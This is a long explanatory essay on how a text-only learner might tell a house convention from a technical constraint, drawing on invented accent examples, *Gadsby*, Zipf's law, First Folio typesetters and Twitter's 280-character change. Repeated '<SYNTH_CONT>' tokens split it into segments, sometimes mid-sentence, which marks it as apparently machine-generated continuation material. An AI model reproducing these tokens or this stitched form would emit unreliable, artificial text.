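Suppose a company's letters to its customers have never contained accented letters, so they address Zoë Müller as "Zoe Muller". Either the old mailing system could not store accents or the staff have a house style of leaving them out. The company then trains a language model on the letters and connects it to a new system that can print any character. The model should keep writing "Zoe" if the omission was house style, but should write "Zoë" if the old system caused it. Wrongly adding accents annoys an editor, who has to remove them, while wrongly omitting them annoys every customer with an accent in her name.

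All three conditions would also hold if the company kept the old system and the staff came to think that names should have their accents. The model could then start typing accents if the style had been the only obstacle, but if the system was an obstacle, a letter to Zoë might be addressed to "Zo?".

### Cases where the ambiguity is harmless

A constraint on what the writer can type may still affect what the reader receives after the writer is free of it. The company might buy new writing software but still send every letter through a printer that has no accented characters. "Zoe" is then the right spelling under either explanation, because the printer still imposes the constraint. Someone who checked only the writing software would wrongly conclude that the constraint had gone.

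The ambiguity doesn't change what the model does when the task is only to continue the corpus. If an archivist asks it to restore a torn-off line in a letter from 1994, it has to work out what was on the page. Under both explanations that was "Zoe", even though the model can print an "ë" now. Next-word prediction, the first stage of a language model's training, consists entirely of tasks like this.

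In other cases the recommendations differ, but the difference doesn't matter. Suppose a collection of reports has two spaces after every full stop, either because the typists learned to type that way or because their word processor inserted the extra space. A learner writing for the web without that word processor would type two spaces if it credited the typists and one if it credited the software. Browsers normally display consecutive spaces as one, so readers would see the same page either way.

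### Why training loss cannot choose

Training adjusts a language model to lower its loss, the average negative log probability it assigns to each next word. If two explanations assign the same probability to each letter in the company's files, they have the same loss on those files. Their losses would differ on letters from the new system, but the files contain none.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, showed this with a simple language. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. These strings follow two rules: the counts match, and no a comes after a b. They then gave the model beginnings such as "abaa", which already break the rule about order and so never occur in the training text. Averaged over 20 training runs, the model completed 43.7% of them so that the counts matched.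 Two other models received extra training, one with helpful examples and one with misleading ones. They reached the same test loss but matched the counts at very different rates.

Real collections of text are less tidy and may include a few documents from other conditions. Suppose one letter in a million came from a machine that could print accents, and the wrong explanation makes its spelling ten times less probable. The average loss per letter then differs by about 2.3 millionths, which training could in principle detect but might well not. Reizinger and colleagues proved a related result for an idealised kind of training text: a model can match the text arbitrarily closely and still be unable to learn a task from examples in its prompt, even when a model that matched the text perfectly could.

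The choice therefore depends on the learner's inductive bias, meaning whatever inclines it towards one hypothesis over another that fits equally well. This bias can come from the network's design, its random starting weights, the training procedure or the other text in the collection. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reported that models with the same pretraining loss could perform differently on later tasks, with larger models doing better than smaller ones.

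### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration across many applications in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on fresh data of the kind it trained on. This differs from the better-known problem of a shortcut that improves the test score. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions, and it would have scored worse on its test images without the ink. In the accent case, by contrast, the two explanations score equally well.

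Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate that depends only on the transmission rate minus the reciprocal of the number of days a person stays infectious. With invented numbers, a disease with a transmission rate of 0.3 a day that lasts ten days and one with a rate of 0.7 a day that lasts two days both initially grow at 0.2 a day, so their early case counts look the same. But about 30% of the population is infected at once at the peak of the first epidemic, compared with under 5% at the peak of the second. In the simulations that D'Amour and colleagues ran, the starting guess for the length of infection determined the forecast.

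They trained larger models repeatedly, changing only something arbitrary each time, usually the random seed, a number that fixes chance elements such as the starting weights. They checked that the copies scored about the same on ordinary test data, then gave them harder tests. Fifty copies of a standard image classifier averaged 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, which rose to 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the photographs. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was almost no help in predicting its score on the pixelated ones.

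The language experiment is closer to the position of a text-only learner. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT from scratch five times on the same text from Wikipedia and a collection of books. They then trained each of the five 20 separate times to judge how similar two sentences are, which gave 100 models. The models' judgments correlated with human ones at between 0.87 and 0.90. They also compared how similar each model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between this gap in similarity and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models, and a model's accuracy did little to predict where it fell in that range. On a second task, working out what a pronoun refers to, models from the same initial training tended to cluster together, so some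 of the difference arose while the models were only predicting missing words.

These tests concern shortcuts and stereotypes, and none compares a convention with a constraint. But they show that how a model treats cases its training left open can depend on chance, even when the text, the network and the test score are the same.

### What later work has added

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, later trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. Every question in the training data fitted both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and one that moves the main auxiliary, as English does. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

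The experimenters used 50 random seeds for each set of training data, and every run scored 100% on new questions of the kind seen in training. On sentences where the rules gave different answers, runs with stable behaviour scored either about 0% or about 100%, while the scores of other runs swung back and forth as training continued.

The training data also included statements for the model to copy unchanged, and these affected which rule the model learned for questions. When none of the statements had a clause in the middle of the main clause, as in "the keys that unlock the cabinet are here", all 50 runs failed to learn the English rule. When all of them did, most runs learned it. So whether a model trained on the company's letters writes accents in names might depend on documents that contain no names. The 50 failures also show that runs can agree and still be wrong. If a developer trained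 several copies and they all wrote "Zoe", this could reflect a bias the copies share, and the developer would learn little about the company from it.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, repeated the question task with 80 seeds per setting and varied the size of the network. With three layers, most runs scored around 70%, and few applied either rule consistently. With six layers, most reached 100% but some fell to 0%, so the larger networks were more consistent but did not all learn the same rule. In a separate experiment, they randomly reset the last part of an existing language model 80 times and retrained it on news text mixed with a small share of multiple-choice questions. At one mixture, the runs split into a group that had learned the answer format and a group that scored near zero. The training loss did not reveal this split, because its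 distribution across runs had a single smooth peak.

Scale seems to bring runs closer together in some respects. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far the next-word predictions of differently seeded models diverge. The predictions of larger models converged again late in training, but those of smaller models never did. Models agreed more on common words and function words than on rare words and content words. Because the measure averages over words, two models could agree closely on it and still differ in the rare contexts where a norm and a constraint would lead to different text. Training a very large model dozens of times is too expensive for almost anyone to try, so estimates of how much the most capable models would vary rely on extrapolation.

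A model can also predict very well without learning the underlying process at all. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a transformer trained on sequences of planetary positions predicted orbits accurately. The experimenters then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, to see how it would extrapolate from limited data. Its predictions did not follow Newton's law, and the formula that best fitted them made no physical sense.

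### What robustness would require

Some learners might nevertheless do well in many new settings. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any such learner must have acquired causal knowledge. Their agent makes one decision, and its reward, or utility, depends on that decision and on an environment of variables that affect one another. Its regret is the expected utility of the best possible decision minus that of its own decision. In their theorem, a distribution shift is a local intervention, which changes a variable's value by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as the do(X = x) of the previous section. A shift can also be a mixture, in which one of several local interventions happens at random.

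For almost all environments, the optimal decisions under all these mixtures determine the causal graph of the variables that affect the utility, along with their probabilities. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, its decisions determine an approximate model, which may lack some weak causal links and has errors that grow in proportion to the regret. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that a good enough causal model is sufficient for low regret.

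The proof uses the points at which an agent's best guess changes, as the 79-character example shows. Suppose an agent must guess whether a document will have short lines, and let x be the unknown share of documents that would still have them without the software limit. The agent is told that someone will force the lines to be short with probability r and will otherwise remove the limit. The chance of short lines is then r + (1 − r)x, and the best guess changes from "long" to "short" when this passes one half. If only the limit had kept lines short, x is 0 and the guess changes at r = 0.5. If either cause was enough, as in the mixture from the previous section, x is 0.29 and the guess changes at about r = 0.3. An observer can therefore work out x from the switching point, even though the agent never mentions causes.

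The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not alter the parts of the environment that determine its utility. Guessing the next word is like this. Drafting a letter may not be, if the draft changes what the reader does next.
- At least one shift changes which decision is best.
- Regret is low under every mixture of local interventions, including interventions on variables that the agent cannot see.
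- The agent knows which shift has happened. This makes the result stronger, because coping with an unannounced shift is harder and needs at least as much knowledge.

Richens and Everitt expected that the assumption about the agent's influence could be dropped. Ceriscioli and Mohan claim that it can be in the title of a later paper, which is listed in the references of *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026).

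The theorem shows that an agent that succeeds under shifts must have causal knowledge. A low loss on the company's letters is success in only one setting, so the theorem does not imply that a language model that achieves it must know why the letters are regular. Richens and Everitt say that an agent cannot learn a causal model, or generalise as the theorem requires, if its training data do not identify that model. In their example, a learner has unlimited pairs of features and labels but cannot tell which causes which, and no amount of training on those pairs will make it robust to changes in both. Similarly, a text-only learner whose evidence fits both the house style and the old mailing system cannot be robust in both worlds, which is in line with the minimum error that Khanzadeh and colleagues proved.

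The theorem also omits selection bias, a source of regularity that matters for text. Richens and Everitt note that a new selection bias is not naturally an intervention on a variable. A filter that discards web pages with swear words creates such a bias, so an agent that succeeds under every shift the theorem covers might still fail when someone removes the filter. The proof shows that someone could reconstruct the causal model from enough of the agent's decisions, but it doesn't imply that the agent contains anything like a diagram of causes.

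How much causal knowledge a learner needs depends on what it has to be good at. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a companion result for agents that achieve many different goals in one unchanging environment. These agents must have learned how their actions lead from one state to the next, but they need not have learned how the variables within a state cause one another. A model could therefore handle every kind of letter the company had sent on the old system without having learned what kept the accents out.

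Someone watching the model from outside has much the same problem. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers an observer who sees everything an AI system does in one environment. Two accounts of the system's beliefs about the world both fit that behaviour but imply opposite decisions after an intervention. The observer may still be able to rule out some decisions. But a long record of "Zoe" from the old system does not settle what the model will write on the new one.

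### Keeping or dropping the pattern

A learner that cannot identify the cause can still give each explanation a probability and weigh the harm of each possible mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the missing accents are a convention with probability 0.4 and a result of the old system with probability 0.6. Breaking a real convention wastes the editor's time, which counts as a loss of 1. Keeping a pointless restriction irritates customers, which counts as a loss of 3. The right choice has a loss of 0.

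Omitting the accents is a mistake with probability 0.6, so its expected loss is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Including them is a mistake with probability 0.4, so its expected loss is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The model should write "Zoë" because including the accents has the lower expected loss.

A learner should generally keep the pattern when the probability of a convention times the harm of breaking it exceeds the probability of a mere constraint times the harm of keeping it. If breaking a convention does 1 unit of harm and keeping a mere constraint does 3, the probability of a convention has to be above 0.75. A learner that thought a convention 70% likely should therefore still put the accents in, even though a convention is the more probable explanation.

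| Probability of a convention | Cost of breaking a convention | Cost of a pointless restriction | Expected cost of keeping | Expected cost of dropping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 3 | 1.8 | 0.4 | Drop |
| 0.8 | 1 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Keep |
| 0.4 | 6 | 3 | 1.8 | 2.4 | Keep |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Keep |

The third row might describe a firm whose clients feed its letters into software that crashes on accented characters. Only the stakes differ from the first row, since the evidence about the cause is the same.

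### When to ask

The model could also ask someone at the company. If the answer is certain to be right, the only loss is from asking the question. In the first row of the table, asking is better than either choice if that loss is less than 0.4, the expected loss from acting on the model's best guess. In the third row, asking is better if the loss is less than 1.8.

This calculation is standard decision theory. *Value of Information* (2026) traces it to a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer and applies it to AI assistants that must decide whether to question a user. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, proves a version for robots with unclear instructions. If the robot's probabilities are correct, asking is the best choice exactly when the answer reduces the expected loss from the decision by more than the loss from asking. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses expected regret in a similar way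 to model when people ask for clarification.

Answers are often unreliable, and staff who have always written "Zoe" may not know why. Suppose the person asked is right 90% of the time, whichever explanation is true. Following the answer then reduces the model's expected loss from 0.4 to 0.22, so the question is worth at most 0.18. If the person is right only 75% of the time, the question is worth nothing, because the answer "it's our style" would raise the probability of a convention from 0.4 to only about 0.67. That is below the 0.75 needed to leave the accents out, so the model would put them in whatever the answer. With these numbers, an answer has to be at least 82% reliable to affect the decision.

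An assistant that asked whatever would reduce its uncertainty most might still ask that question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares the two approaches. Its main system asks only if the expected improvement in the decision is enough to justify asking rather than acting at once, while a rival version treats information as valuable in itself.

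The model has more reason to ask when it would otherwise repeat the same guess many times. If it is about to write 100 letters to customers with accents in their names and will get no feedback along the way, acting on its best guess has an expected loss of 40. One reliable answer would cover all 100 letters, so asking would be worthwhile even if it were quite troublesome.

All of this assumes that the learner knows it is unsure. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested language models on programming tasks whose descriptions left out something that mattered. On one set of short Python problems, all ten programs a model wrote for a task behaved the same way in between 50.3% and 73.0% of the incomplete tasks, depending on the model and the version of the problems. A rule of asking only when the programs disagree would not have prompted a question on those tasks. A learner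 that doesn't recognize its uncertainty acts as though the probability of a convention were 0 when the evidence supports 0.4. With the costs in the third row of the table, it would put the accents in without asking, at an expected cost of 2.4. Asking would have had a lower expected cost even if the question had cost 2, provided the answer was reliable.

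## What can the text alone reveal about its cause?

In the 79-character example, the learner could not distinguish the norm from the software limit, partly because it recorded only whether each document's lines were short. Real documents contain much more information. If two explanations predict the same main pattern but different features elsewhere on the page, a learner can tell them apart just by reading.

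### Damaged words and whole words

A typist who carries on with a broken E key leaves misspellings like "walkd", because the letter is lost after she has chosen her words. A writer who avoids the letter chooses words that don't contain it, so the words in the text are complete.

A typist who notices that a key is broken can also choose words that don't need it. She might type "I will go at noon" instead of "I will leave at twelve", and her pages will then look like those of someone who avoids the letter on purpose. The broken key is still the cause, but it now affects the text through her word choices, so the absence of words with missing letters is no longer evidence against a broken key.

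Some workarounds for a broken E key are easier to detect. If a typist puts an apostrophe or a 3 wherever an E should go, readers will suspect a broken key, because someone with a working one has little reason to do this. Wright expected readers of *Gadsby* to think he had replaced the Es with apostrophes, and he denied it in his introduction.

The wording of *Gadsby* is sometimes strained. Keats's line about a thing of beauty becomes "a charming thing is a joy always", and the narrator says he has to call a cinema a "film show" because of the story's "strict orthography". These substitutions show that something kept Wright from the usual words, but either the string on his typewriter or his own resolve would have produced them.

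Even inferring a broken key from "walkd" requires some knowledge of the world: that keys break, that a broken key omits letters but doesn't replace words with synonyms, and that people usually write words in full. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, a learner cannot get this kind of causal knowledge from frequencies alone.

### Cut-off text, crowding and violations

Text that stops in an odd place is often a sign that a device cut it off. If a library catalogue lists "An Inquiry into the Nature and Caus" and "The Life and Opinions of Tristram S", the software probably has a limit of 35 characters. Both entries are exactly that long, and no librarian abbreviates titles like this. The clue disappears if a librarian who knows about the limit shortens the titles to fit.

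People who shorten their text to fit a limit leave a different trace. The lengths cluster just below the limit, as tweets did when Twitter allowed only 140 characters. Suppose a conference receives 60 abstracts of 221 to 230 words, 58 of 231 to 240, 140 of 241 to 250 and none longer. If the counts would otherwise have tapered off smoothly, the last group should contain about 56 abstracts. Writers probably cut the other 84 or so to fit.

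Crowding shows that authors respond to a threshold, but not whether the submission form rejects longer abstracts or authors merely think that 250 words is the proper maximum. The table compares four things that might happen to longer abstracts.

| What happens to abstracts over 250 words | Lengths near the limit | How the abstracts end |
|---|---|---|
| Software cuts them off | Many at exactly 250, none above | Often in mid-sentence |
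| A filter discards them | No crowding, none above | Normally |
| Authors trim them because the form rejects them | Crowding just below, none above | Normally |
| Authors trim them because of a norm | Crowding just below, usually a few above | Normally |

The last two rows differ only in the violations. A device that makes something impossible allows no exceptions, though a later step in the process may add some. People who follow a norm sometimes forget it or decide that an abstract needs to be longer. If no later step lengthens abstracts, a single abstract of 262 words is enough to show that the form did not reject everything over 250.

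The absence of violations is weaker evidence. If one author in 1,000 breaks the norm, a collection of 300 abstracts will contain no violations about 74% of the time. As a rule of thumb, after n documents without a violation, a reader can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. With 3,000 abstracts that limit is 0.1%, which is still compatible with a norm that nearly everyone keeps, and no finite collection can rule out a norm that everyone keeps.

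The type of violation also helps identify the cause. Exceptions to a norm tend to come from newcomers, people in a hurry, or writers with a good reason. When the restriction is a price, they come from people who think the extra words are worth the money. Faulty equipment produces errors that begin on a particular date or come from a particular office. But a diligent copy editor may remove all of this evidence before publication.

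### The stray Es in *Gadsby*

The printed text of *Gadsby* breaks its rule against the letter E four times. A transcriber's note in the Project Gutenberg edition confirms that the 1939 book contains "the" three times and "officers" once. One "the" is in the phrase "Amongst the boys", which introduces some of the characters. A note after the story nevertheless claims that no word in it contains the letter. Ordinary English prose of about 50,000 words would have well over 20,000 Es.

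The four strays, like the introduction, show that the printer's equipment could print an E. They also show that nobody caught every E in proof, but not who put them there. If the E bar stayed down throughout, as Wright says, his typewriter could not have printed them, and the typesetter is the most likely source. A typesetter holding a phrase in his head while setting it could easily add a "the" without noticing. But Wright could also have written the words in by hand while correcting the typescript, or untied the bar for a few pages. He says that many Es nearly slipped in.

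The book's other misprints don't settle the matter, because either Wright or the typesetter could have made such errors. The transcriber corrected twelve of them, including "satisfication", "coudn't" and "Taking about what?" None is a word missing an E, which fits Wright's claim that he wrote whole words.

The printer knew at least part of the rule, because Wright told him to leave the word "Chapter" off the chapter headings, which have only Roman numerals. There is also evidence that the story about the string is older than the printed book, since Papers Past's *50,000 Words Without an "E"*, a newspaper report from 1937, describes Wright tying down the E bar and finishing 50,110 words. The reporter may well have heard this from Wright, so it is not independent confirmation. The typescript would be better evidence. If the four words were missing from it, the mistakes must have been introduced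 later, and if they were typed in it, the bar cannot have been down the whole time.

### Random typing and Zipf's law

Whether two causes look alike in a text can depend on which features a reader compares. The dispute over Zipf's law is an example. In a long text, a word's frequency is roughly a constant divided by its rank, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. The linguist George Kingsley Zipf attributed this pattern to people's tendency to communicate with as little effort as possible. In 1957, the psychologist George Miller showed that a monkey hitting keys at random would produce a similar pattern.

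1. The monkey hits the space bar 18% of the time, and otherwise hits one of 26 letters, all equally likely. Any unbroken run of letters counts as a word.
2. There are 26 possible one-letter words and 676 two-letter words. Each extra letter multiplies the number of possible words by 26.
3. The probability of hitting a particular letter is 0.82/26, or about 1 in 31.7. Any given word is therefore 31.7 times rarer than a given word that is one letter shorter.
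4. Shorter words are always more common, so a list of words by frequency is also a list by length. Each time the rank grows by a factor of about 26, the frequency falls by a factor of about 31.7.
5. Frequency is therefore roughly proportional to 1/r^a, where r is the rank and a = ln 31.7 / ln 26, or about 1.06. In the simplest form of Zipf's law, a is 1.

Since the monkey does not care about effort, the curve alone is not evidence that writers do.

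Other features of real text are also evidence against the monkey model. The monkey's 26 one-letter words are all equally common, whereas English has very few one-letter words and its most common word is "the". In 1968 the psychologist Davis Howes objected that Miller's argument requires words to rank strictly by length, and *Entropy Estimation Using a Linguistic Zipf–Mandelbrot–Li Model for Natural Sequences* treats this objection as decisive.

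The curve is also only approximate. *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts* tested three exact versions of the law on 31,075 English texts, and the most successful version fitted just over 40% of them. *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech* explains that the errors are consistent. For example, the most common words are less frequent than the law predicts. An explanation that reproduces the straight line but not these errors is incomplete.

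Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg (2010), in *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution*, used three statistical tests to compare the ranks of words in real texts with those in randomly typed ones, instead of judging the fit by the look of the graph. The ranks were inconsistent, even when they took the settings for the random typing from the real text they were trying to match.

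The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi raised a different objection in *Zipf's word frequency law in natural language* (2014). People choose known words for their meanings rather than producing letters at random, and he looked for signs of this in word frequencies. He found that words for the same basic meanings have similar frequencies in different languages, even though the words look nothing alike. He also gave people invented names for eight kinds of alien creature and asked them to write a story about the creatures. The names appeared in the stories with near-Zipfian frequencies. Random spelling cannot explain this, because the names were fixed in advance.

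These results are strong evidence that random typing does not produce real texts, but they do not establish Zipf's explanation. Salge, Ay and colleagues (2015), in *Zipf’s Law*, derived the law from least effort by assuming that the effort of using a word grows with the logarithm of its rank, as they expect for words built from letters or sounds. This assumption, like Miller's argument, relies on the fact that the number of possible words grows exponentially with their length. Lestrade (2017), in *Unzipping Zipf’s law*, got the law from a computer model that combines word classes of different sizes with a need for words to be specific but reusable. Neither factor was enough alone, and the model departed from the ideal curve as real language does.

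In *Miller's monkey updated* (2020), Spencer Caplan, Jordan Kodner and Charles Yang used a new version of the monkey to study a different pattern, which is that short, common and easily pronounced words tend to have more meanings. Some researchers had seen this as a sign of efficiency, because listeners can usually tell from context which meaning a speaker intends. The updated monkey makes up words under realistic constraints on sound and meaning, but without regard to whether they are useful for communication. Its vocabularies showed similar patterns, and for the period since 1900 they looked even more efficient than the real vocabulary of English.

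Their result shows that the apparent efficiency could have arisen without any pressure for efficiency, but not that it did. The monkey's rules about sound came from real languages, and speakers may have shaped those rules partly for convenience. The result is compatible with that of Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg, who tested a cruder monkey on a different measure.

### The typesetters of the First Folio

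The First Folio, the collected edition of Shakespeare's plays from 1623, is a harder case because the possible causes are all people. In 1920, Thomas Satchell noticed that some parts of *Macbeth* mostly used the spellings "doe", "goe" and "here", while others mostly used "do", "go" and "heere". The simplest explanation was that two typesetters had divided the work, and later scholars called them A and B.

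An author's habits might change during a play, but they would be unlikely to change exactly at a page break. The same combinations of spellings also recur in other plays. Some of the Folio plays follow earlier printed editions that still exist, so scholars can see where a typesetter changed the spelling. These spellings are process-imposed relative to the author, since they reached print whatever he wrote, though for the typesetter they are mostly a matter of habit.

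Charlton Hinman extended this work in *The Printing and Proof-Reading of the First Folio of Shakespeare* (1963). He also tracked individual pieces of damaged type from page to page, which helped him work out the order of the pages and which case of type each page was set from. He combined this evidence with the spellings to distinguish five typesetters. Later scholars have argued for more.

Scholars gave less weight to spellings in tightly filled lines, because those spellings might reflect the width of the column and not the typesetter's preference. A typesetter had to make each line of metal type fill the column, so he could set "do" instead of "doe" to save space, or "doe" instead of "do" to use it up. He didn't have this pressure in a short line of verse, where he could fill the remainder with blank spacing. Short lines therefore come close to a release test within a single text, because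 they show what the typesetter did without the constraint.

The bibliographer D. F. McKenzie argued in "Printers of the Mind" (1969) that scholars were inferring more from such evidence than it could support. He had studied the records of Cambridge University Press from around 1700, which showed what individual workmen did and earned. Their output varied greatly from week to week, and the press worked on several books at once. Bibliographers had often assumed a steady pace and a simple division of labour, and used these assumptions to reconstruct the work of printing houses that left no such records. McKenzie argued that many different working arrangements could have produced the same printed evidence.

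His main targets were reconstructions of the work schedule, so his argument does not refute the spelling tests. But those tests depend on a similar assumption, that each typesetter's preferences were stable and differed from his colleagues'. A typesetter who followed his copy closely one day and not the next could be mistaken for two people, and two typesetters with the same training could be mistaken for one. No record survives of who set which page of the Folio, so nobody can check the attributions directly. An attribution is much better supported when several kinds of evidence agree, such as spelling and damaged type, but only if they don't all rely on the same mistaken assumption.

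### When someone knows the answer

In *Reverse Engineering Configurations of Neural Text Generation Models*, Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020) generated articles with Grover, an early language model that writes news, changing one setting at a time. They then trained classifiers to identify the setting from the article alone. Because they had generated the articles themselves, they could check whether the classifiers were correct. Across ten tasks, the best classifier was right 49% of the time on average, compared with 29% for guessing.

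The settings that were easiest to detect limited Grover's choice of words. With one of them, top-p, set to 0.75, the model can choose only from the most likely next words that together make up 75% of the probability. This is a process-imposed regularity much like a missing key, except that the excluded words change at every step. Given an article produced with one of three top-p values, a classifier could identify the value 70% of the time, whereas guessing would have been right a third of the time. The size of the model was harder to detect, and in one task the length of the opening passage that the model had to continue was barely detectable.

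Classifiers that ignored word order did almost as well as the others, so most of the evidence was in the choice of words. But these classifiers had learned from tens of thousands of articles with known settings, whereas Hinman had no pages with the typesetter's name on them. The classifiers also only had to choose among a few settings of one known program. A different model that had learned to prefer common words might have produced articles that looked like Grover's output with a low cut-off, and the experiment didn't test whether a classifier could tell the difference.

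### Does a large corpus contain the missing experiments?

A modern language model learns from a vast number of documents by people with different equipment, readers and habits, and some of those writers describe how they write. Such a corpus may already contain many of the comparisons an experimenter would want to make. If so, the argument that a text-only learner can't tell a convention from a constraint applies to far fewer cases than the simple examples suggest.

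In *Words as Difference Makers*, Pietsch (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that language models do learn causal structure from text. He thinks they use what he calls variational induction, which finds causes by comparing cases whose circumstances differ. If two cases differ in only one circumstance and the outcome changes, that circumstance matters. If the outcome stays the same, the circumstance is irrelevant, at least given the other circumstances. People use this method to find out which switch controls the ceiling light in an unfamiliar room.

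For a language model, the circumstances are the preceding words and the outcome is the next word. Pietsch's example is a sentence saying that the English word "dog" translates to the German "Hund". The last word changes if "French" replaces "German" or "cat" replaces "dog", but not if "token" replaces "word". A model that gets any of these substitutions wrong will predict some of the sentences badly, so training tends to correct the error. Variety therefore matters more than repetition, and Pietsch points out that developers look for text from many fields and usually delete duplicates.

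Pietsch accepts that this can fail. Suppose the only two examples are a sentence about the English word "dog" in German and one about the English token "cat" in French. Three words change at once, and nothing shows which of them changed the translation. The same problem arises whenever two words always occur together. He suggests that networks can resolve such cases because their narrow layers force them to compress information, which leads to a simple model. That would not help distinguish the norm from the software limit, since neither explanation is simpler.

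The method also requires what Pietsch calls the homogeneity condition, which is that everything that might affect the outcome, apart from the circumstance under examination, must stay the same. For a language model, this means assuming that the preceding text determines the next word, or at least its probability, because any other relevant circumstance already shows up in the text. Pietsch admits that the assumption can fail but considers it reasonable for well-posed questions to a chatbot. It is much less safe when inferring what caused a regularity, because letters rarely contain any mention of the typewriter, the editor or the filter that let them into the corpus.

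In his own example of a misleading correlation, rain makes streets wet, and people wear raincoats in 95% of the cases where the street is wet. A model that sees both rain and raincoats should learn to rely on the rain, because relying on the raincoats sometimes gives the wrong answer. It can learn this only because the data record both, and because one sometimes occurs without the other. In the company letters that always say "Zoe", neither the house style nor the old mailing system appears.

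Letters from other companies might provide the missing evidence. Suppose many of them name the software at the foot of the page, and some companies leave out accents even though their software can print them. A model could then learn that some house styles omit accents, and how common those styles are among companies with each kind of software. That would be useful evidence about the first company, although its own reason might still be unusual. A date would help less. If the company's letters say "Zoe" before 2001 and "Zoë" afterwards, the year predicts the spelling very well, but the company may have changed both its software and its house style that year.

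Corpora also contain reports of interventions. For example, an office manager might write in an online forum that names came out correctly as soon as she replaced the mailing system. If her report is true and concerns the same system, it gives readers the result of an experiment they did not run. Style guides sometimes report causes too.

Andrew Lampinen, Stephanie Chan and colleagues emphasised the difference between passive learning and learning from observational data alone in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023). A passive learner takes no actions during training, but its data may include the results of other people's experiments.

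Researchers trained agents to imitate an expert that first experimented on a set of variables to see which affected which, and then used the results to reach a goal. The agents only imitated recorded behaviour during training. When they could act for themselves in the test, they experimented and used causal links that had not been present in any training example. The researchers also found that a language model trained only on next-word prediction could use such a strategy if its prompt contained a few examples of experiments, with explanations.

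The agents had learned how to find out about causes, but they still had to act on the new system to learn how it worked. The result therefore assumes that a learner can intervene when it matters and see what happens. A model connected to the company's new mailing system could print a test letter to Zoë Müller and, if it had some way to see the page, learn whether the accent came out. The test would not explain why the old letters have no accents, because the old system is gone. It also would not show whether the staff object to accents, unless one of them read the letter and replied.

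## What does a change in the production process reveal?

The company's old mailing system is gone, but the owner of a system still in use sometimes changes a setting for everyone. Such a change is a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one cause much as an experimenter would. On 7 November 2017, for example, Twitter raised the maximum tweet length from 140 to 280 characters, and several groups of researchers compared tweets from before and after the change.

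A text-only learner with enough dated tweets could find this change without help. Before that day, only a small trial group could post more than 140 characters by Twitter's count, but many people did so afterwards.

### Why the switch resembles an intervention

Twitter came close to running the release test when it raised its character limit. Gligorić, Anderson and West (2018), in *How Constraints Affect Content*, argue that the switch was sudden and that most users did not expect it, so they had little reason to change their writing in advance. Twitter also changed the limit for nearly everyone at once, whatever their writing style.

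In September, Fortune (2017) reported that Twitter would try the longer limit on small groups of users. The trial left out Japanese, Chinese and Korean because a tweet in those languages can fit more into 140 characters. Only 0.4% of Japanese tweets used the full 140, compared with 9% of English ones. Those three languages also kept the old limit in November, which made them a useful comparison group.

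Several other things changed at about the same time:

- The display. Twitter stopped counting down the remaining characters and showed a circle that gradually filled up.
- The counting rules. For example, a Chinese, Japanese or Korean character now counted as two.
- The news. People had different things to tweet about in late November than in late October.
- Novelty. Twitter said that many people in the trial used all 280 characters in the first few days because they were new, according to Silicon UK's *Twitter Increases 280 Character Tweet Limit For Everyone*.
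- Expectations. Twitter told users that it wanted them to express themselves more easily, while some of them complained that longer tweets would spoil their feeds, as Fortune reported.

The change in expectations is the most awkward of these, because the release test holds expectations fixed. Someone who thought tweets should be terse learned on the same day that the limit had doubled and that the company approved of longer tweets. If her tweets then became less terse, either could be the reason. A randomised experiment would not entirely avoid this problem. Gligorić and colleagues point out that people with different limits would share one platform, where their norms might clash.

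### The crowding at 140 characters

The clearest results concern length. Gligorić, Anderson and West (2020), in *Adoption of Twitter's New Length Limit*, used a 1% sample of tweets from January 2017 to October 2019, covering 20 languages that got the new 280-character limit and the three that kept the old limit of 140. Before the change, about 9% of English tweets were exactly 140 characters long. Across the 20 languages, tweets of 136 to 140 characters fell from 7.0% of the total to 1.2%. A smaller cluster then formed at the new limit and grew for about six months. At the end of the study, tweets of 276 to 280 characters made up 1.5% of the total.

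When the limit rose from 140 to 280 characters, the crowding of tweets at the limit moved with it. If users had thought that 140 characters was the proper length for a tweet, the crowding should have stayed there. The languages with the most tweets at exactly 140 before the switch also tended to have the most at exactly 280 afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.92. People trimming their messages to fit would produce this pattern, and the second crowding would be weaker because fewer messages need 280 characters.

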